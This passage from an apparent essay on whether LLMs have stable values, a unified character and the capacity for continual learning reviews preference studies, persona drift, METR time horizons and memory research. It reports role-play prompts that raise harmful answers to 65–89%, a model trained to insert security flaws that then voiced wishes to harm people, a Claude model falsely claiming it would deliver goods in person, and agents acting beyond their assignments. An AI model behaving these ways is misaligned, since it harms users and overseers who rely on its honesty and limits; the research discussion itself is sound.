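Scores of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y and y over z but z over x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that LLMs have value systems "in a meaningful sense", including some unwelcome values, such as valuing AIs above people.

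Since each choice was sampled separately, this is evidence that the network is consistent across many conversations, but not yet that it has goals. An LLM that always names the larger of two cities is consistent because it has learned which cities are larger. An LLM could likewise rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how a certain kind of person would rank them.

Other researchers have found less consistency. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied surveys meant to measure which culture's values an LLM shares. The results changed with the format of the questions, and an LLM's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others.

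Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They tested a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly every model broke this rule more often than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

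Chawla and colleagues suggest that an LLM may work like the divided board, with several consistent rankings that each determine some of its answers. They estimated how many rankings were needed to account for each model's answers. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five. The combined answers of many people needed between two and three.

These results weaken the case for a single set of values, but less than they seem to. The stricter rule assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it vary by outcome, and a single ranking with unequal noise can break the rule. Only true cycles, like the one with the athlete, exclude such a ranking. One model also needed more than four rankings for half-lives, which are a matter of fact, so several rankings may reflect several ways of guessing rather than several sets of values.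 Chawla and colleagues say only that LLMs behave *as if* they had such rankings.

A system's preferences might not motivate it, even if its choices are perfectly consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first estimated the preferences of seven LLMs, and the resulting scores predicted 94% of the choices that hadn't been used to estimate them. They then asked each LLM to write competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The LLM had ranked that outcome high for half the entries and low for the other half. Other LLMs judged the entries without knowing which half each came from.

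| What differed between the two entries | How often the judges chose the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51% |
| Instruction to make a special effort against none | 77% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

The 51% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the LLMs could write better or worse and that the judges could tell, so the LLMs apparently didn't try harder for the outcomes they preferred. This is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes isn't the same as a goal. It doesn't show that LLMs have no goals, since a conscientious translator would also do equally good work for a sponsor she disliked. The LLMs' worse work for harmful causes suggests that some values do affect their behavior.

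The measurement method may explain part of the gap. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices between actions with uncertain results describe an LLM's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. For the same reason, psychologists prefer to watch what people choose when something is at stake.

### How stable the character is

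Developers train a chatbot to play one character in particular, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly three open-weight models keep to it. They had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity. This activity differed most between characters along a direction that ran from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones. They could then track a model's position along this direction during a conversation.

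The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped simulated users with coding and writing. They drifted away from it when a user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. How close they were depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on their previous position. Deliberate attempts to change the character had large effects. When a prompt assigned the model a role that suited a harmful request, it gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the request alone. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

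People normally behave differently with a grieving friend than with a colleague, so drift alone doesn't show a lack of unity. But few people who refuse to help with a crime would agree because someone asked them to pretend to be a criminal. In this respect the three models were much less consistent than most adults. The leading systems of late 2026 are larger and newer, and may be steadier. Lu and colleagues partly fixed the problem in two of the models by limiting how far the models' activity could move from the assistant's end of the direction. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

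*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares an LLM to an author and the assistant to a character in its story, and gives reasons to think this character is fairly unified when the LLM stays in character. In one experiment it discusses, researchers trained an LLM to put security flaws into code, and the LLM then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training examples included a request for flawed code. Marks and colleagues explain that secretly sabotaging code suggests a malicious person, while supplying bad code on request suggests an obedient one. Changing one trait changed the others, as we would expect if the network represented a whole personality rather than a list of separate habits.

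They leave open whether the network has aims apart from the character's. One view likens the network to a creature wearing the assistant as a mask, and another likens it to an operating system that runs the character but has no aims of its own. If the mask view is right, someone who tests only the assistant's goals will miss the network's.

The evidence on self-models is mixed. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models could estimate fairly well whether they knew the answer to a question, though less well for unfamiliar kinds of question. This ability helps a system decide when to look something up. But Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

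LLMs can also be wrong about how they think. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

People also give false explanations of their own behavior. In one experiment, the speaking half of a split-brain patient's brain saw a chicken's claw while the other half saw a snowy scene. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel, which matched the snow, but he explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Human-level intelligence therefore can't require an accurate account of one's own reasoning. It may require knowing what one can and can't do, and by that standard an AI's claim about wearing a blazer is a worse sign than its false description of how it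 adds.

### How long a system can keep going

Persistence is easier to measure than the other parts. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes those people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

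METR attaches several warnings to these figures. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone, and an AI may finish a four-hour task in minutes. A 50% success rate is also low for most jobs, and horizons for 80% success are much shorter. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear goals that a program can score, unlike managing a charity or raising a child.

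Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't pursue a goal through obstacles, because few people could finish a day's programming without changing their approach several times. METR measures a deployed system during one attempt at a task, so the results don't show whether the same network would choose the same goal tomorrow.

They also provide little evidence about initiative, since METR sets every task. Developers can give an agent a simple kind of initiative by using a timer to start it every hour with an instruction to look for something useful to do. A critic may object that the timer, not the agent, started the action. But many people start their working day when an alarm clock goes off, and if the critic replies that people set their own alarms, the disagreement is again about what counts as one's "own".

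In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which agents, sometimes in large groups, acted beyond their assignments. People had started these agents and given them their tasks, but the agents showed some initiative about means by taking steps that nobody had requested. A group of agents may also keep to a goal for longer than any one member by passing on plans and results, much as a company outlasts its employees. A critic who says that AI cannot sustain a long project therefore has to test groups of agents as well as single agents.

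## Learning from experience after training

A new employee usually learns where everything is within a week, and after six months may be answering other people's questions. An LLM's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Some critics conclude that an LLM can't learn as people do, and that human-level intelligence requires continual learning, meaning learning that continues during use.

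The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton said that an LLM learns from records of what people did and won't have such records in normal use, while an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He said that an LLM doesn't change when a user's reply differs from what it predicted, and that developers can't make up for this by teaching it everything beforehand, because the world is too large. A worker, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients want, which may not be what the average client wants.

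Silver and Sutton (2025) make a related case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They complain that AI systems carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. They want agents with a single stream of experience lasting years, such as a language tutor that adapts to one student and judges its success by the student's exam results. But they argue mainly that imitating people can't produce *superhuman* ability in many fields, which could be true even if imitation were enough to reach human level.

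Some heads of AI companies also treat continual learning as something AI still needs. Sam Altman of OpenAI said so when the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said much the same. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in 2026 that the lack of it might not be a barrier, partly because models can already learn a lot within a long context.

### What counts as learning

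The claim that a model's weights don't change in use passes the circularity test, because anyone with access to the weights can compare them before and after a conversation without having to decide whether the system is intelligent.

The claim that an AI "can't really learn" is harder to test. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from 2026, an interviewer objected that chatbots store memories about her and learn within a conversation. Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." If learning means changing weights, a system with fixed weights can't learn by definition, and the critic has yet to explain why intelligence needs that kind of learning. Sutton's own paper with Silver uses a broader definition in a footnote, which allows an agent to adapt by any means, including by using feedback in its context. Ma and Narayanan go further and count changes to an agent's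 "internal or external states", so updating a file of notes would qualify.

A fairer definition is that a system has learned something if an experience makes it better at a later task. A tester could teach a system an invented cipher, then ask it to encode a message an hour later and again after a week. An LLM can pass the one-hour test if the lesson is still in its context. Patel made a similar point when he told Sutton that a model working on a maths problem may notice that its approach is failing and try another. A critic who insists that learning requires weight changes should therefore name something that those changes make possible and that text in the context does not.

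### Context, notes and weights

A deployed system can keep new information in three places. The first is its context, the text it can read at one time. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Someone who read and heard 30,000 words a day would fill that in 25 days. Long contexts also take a lot of computation, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a long context can also overload a model's attention, and they don't expect this method to work for tasks in which information builds up over days or weeks.

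The second place is a store outside the network. Software saves notes or past conversations, searches them later and copies the relevant passages into the context. The notes can last for years, and a user can read and correct them. But the system has to write down the right things and find them again. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. It's easy to note that a client hates phone calls, but a cook couldn't write down everything that tells her a sauce needs salt.

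The third place is the weights. Further training changes how the network processes its input, so it doesn't have to look anything up. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context but says the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and a note saying "watch your feet" would not be enough to fix that, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

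### Why new training erases old skills

Training a network on each new experience as it arrives can improve one skill but damage another, because the same weights serve many skills.

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and responds to an input (a, b) with w₁a + w₂b. Both weights are 1, so its answer to (1, 1) is 2, which is correct. It then has to learn that the answer to (1, 0) is 3. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now answers (1, 0) correctly, but its answer to (1, 1) has changed from 2 to 4.

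Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer in both cases. Training on both cases together can find these weights, but training on the new case alone can't, because w₂ has no effect on that case.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it soon forgot the sums it had learned first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, as developers do when they update a model on a large batch of data. Javed points out that an agent learning from its own experience has only one stream of new examples, and that updating the whole model on a single example damages what it already knew.

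Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own rate of change, so that most would barely change when the network learned something new, and keep adding units with random weights. His group published a method for adding such units in *Nature* in 2024, but the experiments mainly addressed a different problem, that networks trained for a long time lose the ability to learn anything new. Javed says developers would need to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. He and Sutton have founded a company to build such systems, so their confidence is not independent evidence that the methods will work.

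Brains may avoid forgetting by learning at two speeds. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, stores new experiences quickly. In their theory, it then replays them to the cortex, which learns from them slowly, alongside older memories. The theory drew partly on evidence from patients who had lost the hippocampus.

### The patient H.M.

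The most famous of these patients was Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures eased, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events and facts. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds. He didn't recognise the hospital staff and couldn't find his way to the bathroom.

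His measured intelligence did not fall. His IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 two years after it. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives later scores of 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72 (the population average is 100). The same study describes problems with his language, so memory was not his only impairment.

He could also still learn some things. In the 1950s the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he also learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room.

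Other patients show a similar pattern. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* tested seven people with damage to the hippocampus and severe memory loss. Their average IQ was 105, and they had no other cognitive problems.

These cases are strong evidence that people who are already intelligent can reason well while forming almost no new conscious memories, but they don't show that people can reason without any lasting learning. H.M.'s brain was still changing as he practised tracing the star, so he was not equivalent to a network with fixed weights. IQ tests also consist of short problems that require little of the ability he had lost.

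Long projects depend more on memory than short tasks do. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a doctoral student whose hippocampus was damaged by an illness. His verbal IQ was 116, but his memory was so poor that he had to give up his doctorate. He could presumably still have solved a hard problem in an afternoon, but a doctorate requires building on years of earlier work.

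H.M.'s case also doesn't show whether someone could *become* intelligent without forming new memories, because he grew up with a working hippocampus. A better case is KA, a man who suffered a severe lack of oxygen at birth and had memory problems from childhood. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* gives his IQ as 97 and his score on a comparable memory scale as 53. But people like KA still learn a great deal. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus who attended ordinary schools and learned to read, write and remember facts about as well as many of their classmates, despite great difficulty remembering the events of their own day. So a person can develop normal intelligence with a very poor memory for events, but there is no known case of anyone doing so without any lasting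 learning.

An LLM did its lasting learning during training, so the cases count against the claim that a system with fixed weights can't be intelligent at all. They support the narrower claim that a system that can't retain anything new can't master a job over months, but they leave open whether it could do so with good notes.

### What the memory scores measure

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tests of this ability, such as learning the names and hobbies of several fictional people and recalling them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Other tests include applying a user's preferences a week later and summarising the end of a story from the day before. Every test must take place in a new session, with external tools switched off.

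If a network's weights are fixed and it has no outside storage, nothing can carry over from one session to the next. The score of zero therefore follows from how the network is built and tested. It correctly describes the network, but it is weak evidence about a product that can search its user's past conversations. Such a product can easily recall an address from an earlier conversation, though it may not easily recognise a voice it heard two days ago.

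Hendrycks and colleagues call both long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning ways of using a strength to hide a weakness, and they say that looking up facts can't replace an integrated memory of experience. They are right that it's possible to have the first without the second, since a doctor with every patient's file may still lack the judgment of one who has treated those patients for years. But that is a reason to test the judgment of the doctor with the files, rather than to assign a score of zero.

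The models' low scores for retrieving what they had already learned reflect a different weakness. Both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which can occur even on subjects covered in training. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same memory scores, so it does not confirm them independently.

H.M. would also have lost most of the ten points for storage, leaving him a total of about 90 at best. Deducting those points is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a well-educated adult can normally do, but it would be odd to conclude that he was not intelligent.

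### Systems that keep learning

Results since GPT-5 suggest that learning within a task is no longer the main weakness. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran with software that managed its context well, it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people do.

Notes help with longer tasks. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that giving Claude a file for its notes and deleting old material from its context improved its performance on an internal test of long searches by 39%. Deleting the old material alone improved performance by 29%, so much of the gain did not depend on the notes.

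Some deployed systems do change their weights. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests what to type next. Its maker regularly retrains the model on data about how users respond. In September 2025 the company reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28% more often. Javed counts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because he would want to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users.

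Researchers have also made progress on getting models to learn from less material. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without being shown it, up from 33%. But when it studied several passages in turn, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

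The same year, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested a way to reduce forgetting. They taught a small model new facts and measured how far its score on other questions fell. Ordinary retraining cut that score by 89%. When they changed only the few parts of its memory that the model used most heavily for the new facts, it learned them equally well and the score fell by 11%. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a method in which a model given a worked example trains a copy of itself that works without the example. Their model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

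These experiments show that changing a network's weights does not have to cause forgetting. But they involve a limited set of facts or a few skills, and researchers chose what the models should learn. A new employee has to notice what is worth learning, often from a single remark or mistake, and keep doing so for months.
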